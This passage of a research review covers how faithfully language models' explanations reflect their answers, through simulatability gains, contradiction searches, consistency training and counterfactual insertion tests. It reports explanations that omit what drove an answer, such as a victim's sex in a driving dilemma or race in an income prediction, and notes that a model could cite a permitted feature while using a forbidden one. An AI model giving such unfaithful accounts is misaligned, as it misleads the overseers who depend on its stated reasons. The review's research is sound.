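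The medical results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, GPT-4 Turbo also broke the explanations into pieces, and did this correctly for only 57% of the medical ones, compared with 96% for the summaries. Second, a new question can contain all the original details plus one that properly changes the advice. The researchers' example is someone with chest pain during exercise who adds that they have started taking a supplement high in caffeine. The summary results have the opposite weakness, because almost any competent summary mentions the key event and a reader could predict this without an explanation. The study did not measure how often readers could do so.

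### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* brings back the missing comparison. It keeps the idea of predicting answers to related questions, but also measures the observer's accuracy without the explanation, and divides the gain by the largest gain possible. With accuracy as a fraction, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

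If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 78%, they remove 0.08/0.30 of its errors, so the NSG is about 27%. The same 8-point gain from 90% to 98% would give an NSG of 80%. An NSG of 100% means that the observer predicts every answer correctly, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made its predictions worse.

The test works as follows:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
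2. The researchers pick a similar question.
3. A second model, the predictor, receives the first question, the answer to it and the new question, and predicts how the model under test will answer the new one. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model under test answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The questions come from seven datasets and all have two possible answers. Six are tables of records, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. For example, a model uses a patient's age, chest pain and test results to predict whether the patient has heart disease. The other tables concern diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

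For each record, the researchers chose another from the same table that differed in one or two features. Earlier tests had mostly inserted single words or changed one concept at a time, which can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets and used them to test 18 models. Five models served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

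Explanations improved the average prediction for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table shows ten of these models. The last column gives the share of cases the researchers call highly misleading, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
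| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
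| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

These experiments date from January 2026, so they do not cover newer models. The evidence that explanations help on average is strong for the models tested, because the result holds for nearly every combination of model and predictor. But even with the explanation, the predictors were wrong about one time in five on questions with only two possible answers.

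NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models had a negative NSG. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, which means a reader would have predicted its answers better without its explanations.

### Highly misleading explanations

In one dilemma, a car carrying four men can continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that when the brakes have failed, staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation for the first.

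A reader who believed either explanation would have predicted that the model would keep the car on course again. In both versions the models chose the option that killed the men, so the victims' sex may have determined the models' answers, although neither explanation mentions it as a reason. However, each model answered each question only once, and a model that was almost equally likely to choose either option might have changed its answer by chance. Repeating the questions would have shown whether the change was due to chance.

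Chance also affects the overall rates. The researchers had two models answer the questions repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have done. From their figures, it would still have been wrong about 6.4% of the time for Qwen 3 32B and 2.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Some of the 7.4% and 6.2% of cases counted as highly misleading are therefore probably random changes of answer, which an explanation could have accounted for only by stating that the model was unsure.

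The name is also stronger than the definition. A case counts if all five predictors are wrong with the explanation, even if they were all wrong without it. To show that explanations misled the predictors, the researchers would need to count only the cases where predictions were right without the explanation.

On the income questions, changes in education or occupation made a highly misleading case more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. This suggests that most failures were not attempts to hide a bias, though there were exceptions. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction of a person's income when race and marital status changed, and its explanation had mentioned neither.

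### Explanations written by other models

Explanations can improve prediction even if the model that wrote them has no special access to information about itself. For example, any sensible text about heart disease might help a predictor by pointing out which symptoms matter. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

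| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined the company, while Claude's emphasized that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the changed version, she had a higher degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they were given that model's explanation, and wrong when they were given the other model's.

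The advantage appears in every family and is too consistent to be chance. The researchers interpret it as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. Yet the borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of the models' own explanations, so a model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide most of what helped the predictors.

The remaining advantage does not require introspection either. GPT-5.2 may generally treat a short time in the job as important, and would then mention it when justifying this answer even if it had no access to how it reached the answer. To test this, researchers could give the question and answer to a fresh copy of the same model and ask it to explain why someone might have answered that way. If the copy's explanations worked as well as the originals, the advantage would come from the model's general habits of judgement.

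### Does the signal vanish as models improve?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also argues against an older approach to testing, which depends on the model failing in some way. Some of these tests plant a misleading hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Others look for errors in the model's stated reasoning. If hints change 400 out of 1,000 answers, researchers have 400 explanations to examine, but if they change only ten of a better model's answers, researchers have only ten. The researchers call this the vanishing signal problem, and claim that NSG avoids it because even a perfect model should change its answer when relevant facts change.

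The argument about planted hints is sound, because a model that ignores every hint shows that it is robust to them but leaves its explanations untested. However, the researchers did not run the older tests on their 18 models, so they did not measure how much less signal those tests now give. They rely instead on other reports that current models resist such hints.

In their own results, the share of highly misleading cases is about 13% to 15% for the two smallest models in the table and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the other eight. Among those eight, stronger models do not have clearly lower rates. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher rate than Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher rate than Qwen 3 32B. Even the strongest models tested still fail in this way. These results show that counting failures can still be informative when the test uses ordinary questions, so the choice of questions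 may matter more than whether researchers count successes or failures. They do not refute the argument, which concerns failures that researchers provoke.

NSG also distinguishes poorly between the better models. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has the highest score, 36.5%, but its confidence interval overlaps with that of GPT-5.2. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but not among the proprietary ones. The researchers conclude that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. NSG may still be useful for tracking changes within one model family. For example, it rose during the later stages of training for the open Olmo 3 models.

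The measured benefit of explanations could also shrink as predictors improve. With Qwen 3 32B as the predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, which made fewer predictions, they raised it from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. A stronger predictor can work out more from the question and the first answer alone, so the same explanation can add less and score lower.

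### The choice of observer and questions

The five predictors mostly agreed on which models gave more useful explanations, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the gain from explanations. Part of that gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model under test to change its answer. When the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. An explanation can reduce this error just by making the first answer seem firmly held.

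By contrast, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that observers tended to repeat the model's original answer, and that explanations reduced this tendency, especially when that answer was wrong. The explanations helped both people and language models, but the size of the benefit depended on who made the predictions and how the researchers had changed the questions, so there is no single figure for how much explanations help. It's reassuring that two studies with different methods, one of which included people, both found a benefit.

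*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that NSG fell steadily as the two questions were allowed to differ in more features. This is reasonable, since an explanation of one case is less informative about a very different one, but a developer could therefore raise a model's score by choosing more similar pairs.

Tables of records with two possible answers are probably an easy case, because each record has between 8 and 13 features and an explanation can list the important ones and the answer each supports. When the researchers tried ordinary written questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to alter the questions, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Both had scored about 35% on the main test. The subject of these questions, rather than their format, may have made them hard to explain, as it did with the moral dilemmas. Even so, the 11% to 36.5% range should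 not be taken as typical of explanations in general.

### Is predictive value the same as faithfulness?

The case for NSG as a measure of faithfulness starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do. This principle has exceptions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything.

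The reverse inference is more doubtful, because an explanation can support good predictions without describing the process behind the answer. One result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* hints at this. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users predicted behaviour better than the reasoning the models had generated before answering. The researchers suggest that the reasoning was harder to use because it averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, and because nobody had asked the models to pick out the important features. A clear summary can therefore score higher than a fuller record of how the model reached its answer.

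A deeper difficulty is that a wrong explanation can score well when features vary together. Suppose a model predicts whether employees will leave from salary alone, but its explanation cites seniority. Senior employees usually earn more, so a predictor who believes the explanation will usually be right, and the NSG will be high. An executive on a very low salary would expose the mismatch, but the researchers cite that combination as an unrealistic case that their method avoids because it does not occur in the data. Using only realistic pairs makes the test better at showing how explanations perform in ordinary use, but worse at distinguishing between reasons that usually lead to the same answer.

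This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict a model's next answer. It does matter to an employer or regulator who needs to know whether the model used a forbidden feature, because such a feature often varies with a permitted one that the model could cite instead. The researchers acknowledge that NSG is an average, measured where models had no obvious reason to misreport their reasoning. They suggest using it as a training target, much as others have trained models for consistency. That would reward explanations for being predictive, so a model could learn to cite seniority as easily as salary, regardless of which one it used.

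## Contradictions in the explanations of large language models

Simulatability tests reveal contradictions by accident, when a model's answer to a new question conflicts with its earlier explanation. Camburu et al. and Jang et al. deliberately try to cause contradictions, but their search methods suit models whose explanations are one short sentence, and current language models often write paragraphs.

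Nobody appears to have published results from running either search on a language model from 2025 or 2026, although a search of preprints could have missed some. The closest work is by Yeh and colleagues, who tested small, older models with different attacks. One attack keeps the picture the same and replaces words in the question with near-synonyms. When the question was why a woman is wearing goggles, a model's answer was that they protect her eyes. When "wearing" was changed to "using", its answer was "to photograph", because she was using a camera. The earlier searches probably would not have produced a camera as the contradictory reason.

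Yeh and colleagues' other attack removes an object from the picture if the explanation mentions it but the question and answer do not. A good explanation may have to change with the picture, but they scored the new explanations by their similarity to human-written references for the original picture, so a model could lose points for describing the edited picture correctly.

### Which parts of the searches still work

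Both searches only require sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, so they would work on a commercial model whose internals are secret. The context can also stay fixed, with a patient record or a news article in place of the premise, while the questions about it change. Each question needs a fresh session, though, because a model that can see its earlier explanation can repeat it. Contradictory targets remain useful for choosing which questions to ask.

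The other steps need replacing:

| Step | Problem with long explanations | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Templates or word-swapping rules | They change one short sentence, while a paragraph makes many claims | Split the explanation into claims and have a language model contradict each one |
| Reverse explainer trained on each dataset | It needs many examples of inputs paired with explanations | Ask a language model to write the new question |
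| Exact matching | A model will almost never reproduce a paragraph word for word | Use a program that recognises contradictions |

Jang and colleagues trained their reverse explainer on the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E. They knew of no comparable dataset of long explanations to train it on.

A program that recognises contradictions would make mistakes, especially in long explanations, where it has more claims to compare. Two explanations with ten claims each give 100 pairs of claims. If the program wrongly reports a contradiction for 1% of compatible pairs of claims, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm for 63% of compatible pairs of explanations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone would have to check a random sample of the reported contradictions by hand.

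As with the moral dilemmas, researchers would also need to repeat the original question several times, because a current model may contradict itself by chance even when the question stays the same.

### Cross-examining a model

Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, avoid matching whole sentences by asking yes-or-no questions about an explanation. Their method starts from a multiple-choice question and the answer and explanation that the model under test gave:

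1. A language model or a standard text-analysis program breaks the question and the explanation into triples of a subject, a predicate and an object. For example, "the Sikh person was giving information" becomes {Sikh person, was, giving information}.
2. A program looks for patterns in the triples that are likely to make good questions.
3. A language model turns the chosen triples into a yes-or-no question. The pattern, and whether the triples contain a negation, determine the answer that a consistent model should give.
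4. The model under test answers the question, and a final check compares its answer with the expected one.

The program looks for four patterns and prefers those higher on this list:

- **Path:** one of the answer options is the subject of a triple from the question, and the object of that triple is the subject of a triple from the explanation.
- **Branch:** an answer option is the subject of one triple from the question and one from the explanation.
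- **Explanation statement:** an answer option is the subject or object of a triple from the explanation.
- **Question statement:** an answer option is the subject or object of a triple from the question.

In the paper's main example, a Jewish person and a Sikh person share a table at a charity dinner. The Jewish person is donating items for auction, and the Sikh person is handing out flyers about their cause. Asked "Who is giving?", the model explains that the Jewish person was donating items, "so they are giving items", and that the Sikh person was giving information, but then chooses the Sikh person.

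| Pattern | Triples | Follow-up question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | {Jewish person, was, donating items}, {donating items, is, giving items} | If the Jewish person was donating items, were they giving items? | Yes |
| Branch | {Sikh person, was, handing out flyers}, {Sikh person, was, giving information} | Does handing out flyers count as giving information? | Yes |
| Explanation statement | {donating items, is, giving} | Is donating items giving? | No |
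| Question statement | {Sikh person, was, handing out flyers} | Is a Sikh person who was handing out flyers giving? | Yes |

The path question and the explanation-statement question have nearly the same meaning, but their expected answers are opposite, so the final check will report an inconsistency whenever the model gives the same answer to both.

The conflict probably comes from the model's original response. Its explanation treats donating as giving, which supports "yes", but the model did not choose the person who was donating, which supports "no". Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect when an explanation does not match the answer it accompanies. In this example, comparing the expected answers with each other would have revealed the mismatch before anyone asked a follow-up question.

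The example also does not quite fit the stated rules, because the explanation-statement pattern requires an answer option and neither "donating items" nor "giving" is one. The program may therefore apply looser conditions than the published ones.

### How good are the follow-up questions?

Villa and colleagues tested whether their method generates good follow-up questions. They took 20 starter questions from a version of BBQ, a dataset designed to reveal social bias, and had the language model Flan-UL2 answer each one and explain its answer. Three evaluators, from a pool of eight graduate students and researchers, judged each follow-up question. A question earned one point for being coherent, a second for being a yes-or-no question, a third for being able to reveal a contradiction, and a fourth for having the right expected answer, with each point requiring all the earlier ones. Agreement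 between evaluators was 0.649 on Krippendorff's alpha.

They compared their method with one in which a language model writes the follow-up questions and expected answers without any triples, as in the simulatability tests by Chen, Zhong and colleagues. The table shows the best version of each method. A question counts as top-rated if at least two evaluators gave it four points, and a method fails when it produces no question or no expected answer. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

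| Method | Attempts | Top-rated | Failures | Poorer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Examiner | 40 | 18 (45.0%) | 12 (30.0%) | 10 (25.0%) |
| Language model alone | 60 | 23 (38.3%) | 4 (6.7%) | 33 (55.0%) |

The difference between 45.0% and 38.3% could easily be due to chance with so few questions. The researchers also picked the best of 18 versions of Cross-Examiner and the best of nine versions of the alternative, using the same 20 explanations on which they reported the results. This gave Cross-Examiner more opportunities for a lucky result.

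The averages across all versions are better evidence because they do not depend on choosing the best version. About 31% of Cross-Examiner's attempts were top-rated, compared with 20% for a language model alone. Failures are less harmful than poor questions because a program can detect and discard them. Without the failures, 18 of Cross-Examiner's 28 questions were top-rated, compared with 23 of 56 for the language model alone.

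In a consistency test, a question that cannot reveal a contradiction makes the model look more consistent than it is. This was the most common fault when a language model wrote questions alone. On average, 46% of attempts were proper yes-or-no questions that could not reveal a contradiction. A question with the wrong expected answer, by contrast, makes a consistent model look inconsistent.

Having Cross-Examiner write three questions per explanation instead of two did not yield more top-rated questions. On average, 37.5% of its questions were top-rated when it wrote one per explanation, 32.5% when it wrote two and 21.7% when it wrote three. That is 0.38, 0.65 and 0.65 top-rated questions per explanation.

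The method did better on explanations with more sentences, which is encouraging for its use on current models. But the longest explanation had only four sentences, all 20 explanations came from one older model, and Villa and colleagues did not test the method on other datasets.

The evaluators judged the questions and the expected answers, so none of these percentages measures how often a model contradicts itself. Villa and colleagues report no contradiction rate for Flan-UL2. To get one, researchers would have to ask the questions, count the unexpected answers and correct for the share of faulty questions.

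### Contradictions in newer models

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measure the kind of mismatch that Cross-Examiner misses. Their measure is based on weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the explanation and the hypothesis is the model's answer, so a negative value means that the explanation opposes the answer it is supposed to support. They found that more than 62% of explanations by language models were inconsistent with their answers by this measure. This figure does not measure contradictions between answers to different questions.

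Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, did compare answers to different questions, though without asking for explanations. They took sets of 20 items and asked models about the order in time of every pair. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit its answers. The researchers arranged each set in an order based on the model's answers, then counted the answers that went against that order:

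inconsistency = answers against the order / (N(N − 1)/2),

where N is the number of items. For 20 items the denominator is 190.

Across three such sets, inconsistency ranged from 1.05% to 9.50% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 3.68% to 14.74% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The highest of these figures corresponds to 28 answers. All the scores are upper limits, because a better arrangement might conflict with fewer answers. Smaller models did much worse. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers tested, with about 7 billion parameters, scored between 49.60% and 63.68%.

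These results matter for explanations because a model cannot truthfully justify a set of answers that contradict each other. If it explained each answer in the loop by stating which item came first, at least one explanation would be false. However, a model might notice the problem while writing an explanation and change its answer, so the rates for answers given without explanations may not apply to explained ones. The tested models are also older than those now in use.

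### Training models to be consistent

Whereas KNOW, the method of Jang and colleagues, added facts to the input, a later attempt to reduce contradictions changed the model itself. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, gave further training to LLaMA-2 13B, a model from 2023. They created the training data in two steps:

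1. GPT-4 received a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "All birds can fly", and wrote related questions that the explanation would settle, such as "Can penguins fly?"
2. Claude 2 answered and explained the related questions, with the original explanation in view and instructions to stay consistent with it.

The researchers used two different models because language models may favour their own outputs. LLaMA-2 then learned from the resulting questions, answers and explanations.

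What they call consistency is the precision score from the simulatability tests, with a language model playing the reader.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, four training datasets | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Consistency, seven unseen datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Consistency across rephrased questions, unseen datasets | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy, training datasets | 56.1% | 58.8% |
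| Accuracy, unseen datasets | 66.5% | 68.8% |

Consistency on related questions improved on every dataset. The gain was half as large on unseen datasets, at 3.3 points, but it suggests that the model learned something more general than the training questions. GPT-4 wrote the related questions for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kind of question GPT-4 writes. The paper also reports an improvement on every dataset for rephrased questions, but its table shows a drop on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 73.9% to 72.3%, which is small enough to be chance.

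LLaMA-2 could have learned facts as well as consistency from GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were much stronger models. To test how much the improvement depended on them, the researchers had LLaMA-2 generate its own training data for StrategyQA. Consistency then rose by 4.4% in relative terms, compared with about 10% when the stronger models supplied the data, and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

### Consistent but wrong

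Training a model to be consistent can reward it for repeating a mistake. In the researchers' illustration, the model's explanation says that all birds can fly, but the model then correctly answers that penguins can't. The desired answer is that penguins can fly because all birds can. A model that learned from this example would become consistent but wrong about penguins. Claude 2 was instructed to agree with the original explanation, and the method as described has no step for checking whether that explanation was true.

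Training made models more consistent both by changing their explanations and by changing their answers to the related questions. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*, LLaMA-2 gave essentially the same explanation before and after training, with release dates of 2015 and 2014. But the consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because the answers to related questions now agreed with those dates. The dates are right, so this was an improvement. If they had been wrong, the same change would have spread the error to other answers.

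Consistency was also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Across the questions in the unseen datasets, its average correlation with accuracy was 0.099 before training and 0.185 afterwards. Squared, these correlations mean that consistency accounted for about 1% and then 3% of the variation in accuracy. An inconsistent explanation, which Chen, Singh and colleagues suggest is a warning sign of a wrong answer, is therefore only a weak one, and a consistent explanation offers little reassurance that the answer is right.

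Their other results give mixed evidence on whether training made the model consistently wrong. Consistency improved by about 6% in relative terms on questions the model answered correctly and by only about 1% on those it got wrong, so most of the gain did not come from making wrong answers more consistent. However, accuracy fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points on three of the seven unseen datasets, the three on which the model had been most accurate before training. Each drop could be due to chance, but the pattern is what we would expect if training sometimes replaced correct answers with consistent ones.

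Other training results are more encouraging. Zhao and Daumé report that optimising their measure improved faithfulness by up to 9.7%. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, to bring explanations closer to the input words that influenced the answer. This did not reduce accuracy, and it worked better than ordinary finetuning on the same data. Both methods reward agreement between an explanation and the answer it accompanies, so a false explanation need not spread to other questions. However, an explanation that agrees with its answer can still justify a wrong answer.

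Lin and colleagues give an extreme example of why consistency is not enough. A model could describe a world in which every country covers one square metre at the North Pole, without contradicting itself. Nobody would believe such a model, but people could believe one that made smaller errors. Parcalabescu and Frank warn that people may think a model is faithful merely because it "keeps its story straight". A developer who trains for consistency therefore has to check accuracy separately, because the consistency score could rise while the answers got worse.

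### When several models follow the same explanation

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, examined a different kind of agreement. They gave the chain of thought that one model had written for a problem to other models, in place of their own, and checked whether the models all reached the same answer. They used another language model to remove any statement of the answer from the chain of thought, since the models receiving it could otherwise have copied the answer.

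The tests covered five openly available models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On 100 medical calculations, agreement between pairs of models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. On 100 problems that involved working out a rule from examples, it rose from 54% to 62%. The 62% figure came from a chain of thought that several models wrote together. At each step, some models proposed next sentences, and another chose the one it scored as least surprising.

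Much of the agreement on the medical problems was on wrong answers. Average accuracy was 40% or lower with every kind of chain of thought, so pairs of models could both be right in at most 40% of cases. When pairs of models agreed 66% of the time, they must therefore have given the same wrong answer in at least 26% of cases, or about four in ten of their agreements.

A weak model's reasoning could also mislead a stronger one. GPT-OSS-20B answered 43% of the medical problems correctly with its own chain of thought but 24% with the smallest model's. Reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B raised OpenThinker-7B's accuracy from 24% to 44%. We therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is sound from its influence on other models.

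Pal and colleagues also trained two small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They gave the same five models each small model's reasoning from before and after the training.

| Model whose reasoning was shared | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% | 39% | 30% | 29% |
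| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25% | 46% | 25% | 44% |

Agreement among the other models rose sharply for both Llama's and DeepSeek's reasoning, but only Llama's led them to more correct answers. Two models are too few to tell which outcome is more typical.

Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare rated chains of thought from four sources for clarity and how easy they were to follow. They tended to prefer explanations that produced more agreement between models, and their ratings followed this agreement more closely than accuracy. Pal and colleagues advise caution because they compared only four sources. Many participants also lacked the medical knowledge to solve the problems themselves, so they could judge the clarity of the reasoning more easily than its correctness.

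If several models reach the same answer from an explanation, the explanation is probably clear enough to guide them. But the models may share a bias, as Pal and colleagues acknowledge, and if they do, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Agreement is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the other models, like judges, are given only the text.

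## Whether an explanation reports what drove the answer

Researchers can rarely observe why a model gave an answer, but they can sometimes change the answer by adding a word to the input. The new answer then depends on that word, so they can check whether the new explanation mentions it.

### Adding a word that changes the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into the counterfactual test:

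1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the editor, inserts a word or a short run of words that might change the answer.
3. The model under test answers and explains the changed input.
4. If the answer has changed and the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, the test counts that explanation as unfaithful.

In one case, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labels the pair neutral and explains, "Not all men are tall." When the editor inserts "blue" before "suit", the model changes its label to contradiction and explains, "A man is not a tall person."

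The new label is defensible because the suit is black. But the explanation leaves out the colour and gives a false reason, so a reader would conclude that the man's height decided the label.

An explanation may fail the test even if its stated reason influenced the answer. For the premise "Two women having drinks at the bar" and the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar", a model answered contradiction because "Two women are not three women." When the editor inserted "together" before "at a bar", the model answered entailment and explained, "Two women are three women." Under the test, this explanation is unfaithful because it omits "together". But the added word may have disrupted the model's comparison of the two numbers, in which case the explanation accurately describes the model's mistake.

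Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can shift a model's focus to other parts of the input. They expected this to be rare and left it for later work. They also point out that an explanation may report some of the true reasons but omit the inserted one. A failure therefore shows that the explanation left out something that affected the answer.

### Rebuilding the input from the stated reasons

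In their second test, Atanasova and colleagues check whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the answer. They turn the explanation into a new input, give it to the model, and count the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes.

Camburu and colleagues compiled the templates used for e-SNLI. In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis says that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model answers neutral and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." A template turns this explanation into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat." If the explanation were the model's reason, the model should answer neutral again. Instead it answers entailment and explains that one sentence is a rephrasing of the other.

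A better reason for the first answer would have been that nothing in the premise shows the people are about to go inside. The model may have used that reason even though it doesn't appear in the explanation.

ComVE, another dataset in the study, asks which of two sentences violates common sense. The researchers replace the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. In one pair, a man visits a doctor to cure his sickness in one sentence and goes to a lawyer in the other. One model correctly rejected the lawyer sentence because "Lawyers do not treat people." When that explanation replaced the doctor sentence, the model rejected the explanation and wrote, "Lawyers treat people."

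This test has weaknesses too. A bare sentence such as "People are talking" looks quite different from the photograph captions the model trained on, so the answer may change because the input is unusual. The explanation may also be true but incomplete, leaving out information that the rest of the original input supplied.

### How often explanations failed

Atanasova and colleagues applied the tests to four designs built on T5-base, a small language model. Some designs had an answer as input when they generated the explanation, and others did not. The table gives the range across the four designs. For the counterfactual test, the range combines results from insertions by the editor and random insertions of adjectives and adverbs.

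| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, items where the explanation omitted the insertion | Failures as a share of all items | Failures on rebuilt inputs, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% | not tested |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% | 23–40% |

The editor and the random method each tried four candidate insertions at each of four positions, and an item counted as a failure if any one of them failed. The share of items that failed is therefore not an estimate of how many of a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The researchers note that trying more insertions could raise the rate, just as a more thorough inconsistency search finds more contradictions.

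How often explanations omit an inserted word also depends on the kind of word. With one design on e-SNLI, explanations omitted 60% of the random insertions that changed the answer, but only 46% of the editor's insertions that did. Atanasova and colleagues suggest this is because the random words were rarer in the dataset. A model that has learned to imitate human explanations may seldom write a word like "semi-formal", regardless of how the word affected its answer.

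The low failure rate for rebuilt e-SNLI inputs partly reflects how few explanations the researchers could use. They could use only those matching templates whose two slots contained full sentences, which left 39% to 45% of the items. Of those, 17% to 24% failed (calculated from the published table). The paper's text gives a maximum of 14% of all items for e-SNLI, but no figure in the table exceeds 9.7%. The researchers could not write rules for rebuilding CoS-E questions.

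No design was consistently the most faithful. Explaining before answering again brought no reliable benefit.

### Explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the counterfactual test every time by copying the whole input into its explanation. The copy would always contain the inserted word, but a reader would not learn which words mattered. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) argue that a useful explanation has to mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones.

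They also object to scoring the effect of an insertion as yes or no. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, even though its effect is far larger.

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the size of the effect with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the labels:

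TVD = ½ Σ |P(label before) − P(label after)|.

In the main example, the premise describes three people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." Llama 2 70B explains its first answer with "The horses could be scrawny or not." The researchers then change "horses" in the premise to "joyous horses".

| Label | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
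|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Neutral | 75.0% | 4.9% | 70.1 |
| Contradiction | 23.6% | 94.4% | 70.8 |

Half of the total change is about 70 percentage points, so the TVD is 0.70. The new explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", mentions the inserted word.

The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). Suppose four insertions have TVDs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is 0.98 for a model that mentions only the first two words and 0.14 for one that mentions only the first and third. A model that mentions all four would get a perfect result on the original test, but its CCT score is undefined because its mentions never vary.

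The two scores can give opposite impressions of the same explanations. The table shows results for Llama 2 models that answered before explaining, imitating 20 human-written examples in the prompt. ECQA has the same kind of question as CoS-E but longer human explanations. "Omitted" is the percentage of answer-changing insertions that the explanation did not mention.

| Model | e-SNLI: omitted | e-SNLI: CCT | ECQA: omitted | ECQA: CCT | ComVE: omitted | ComVE: CCT |
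|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 | 30.4% | 0.047 | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4% | 0.227 | 28.6% | 0.055 | 82.0% | 0.036 |
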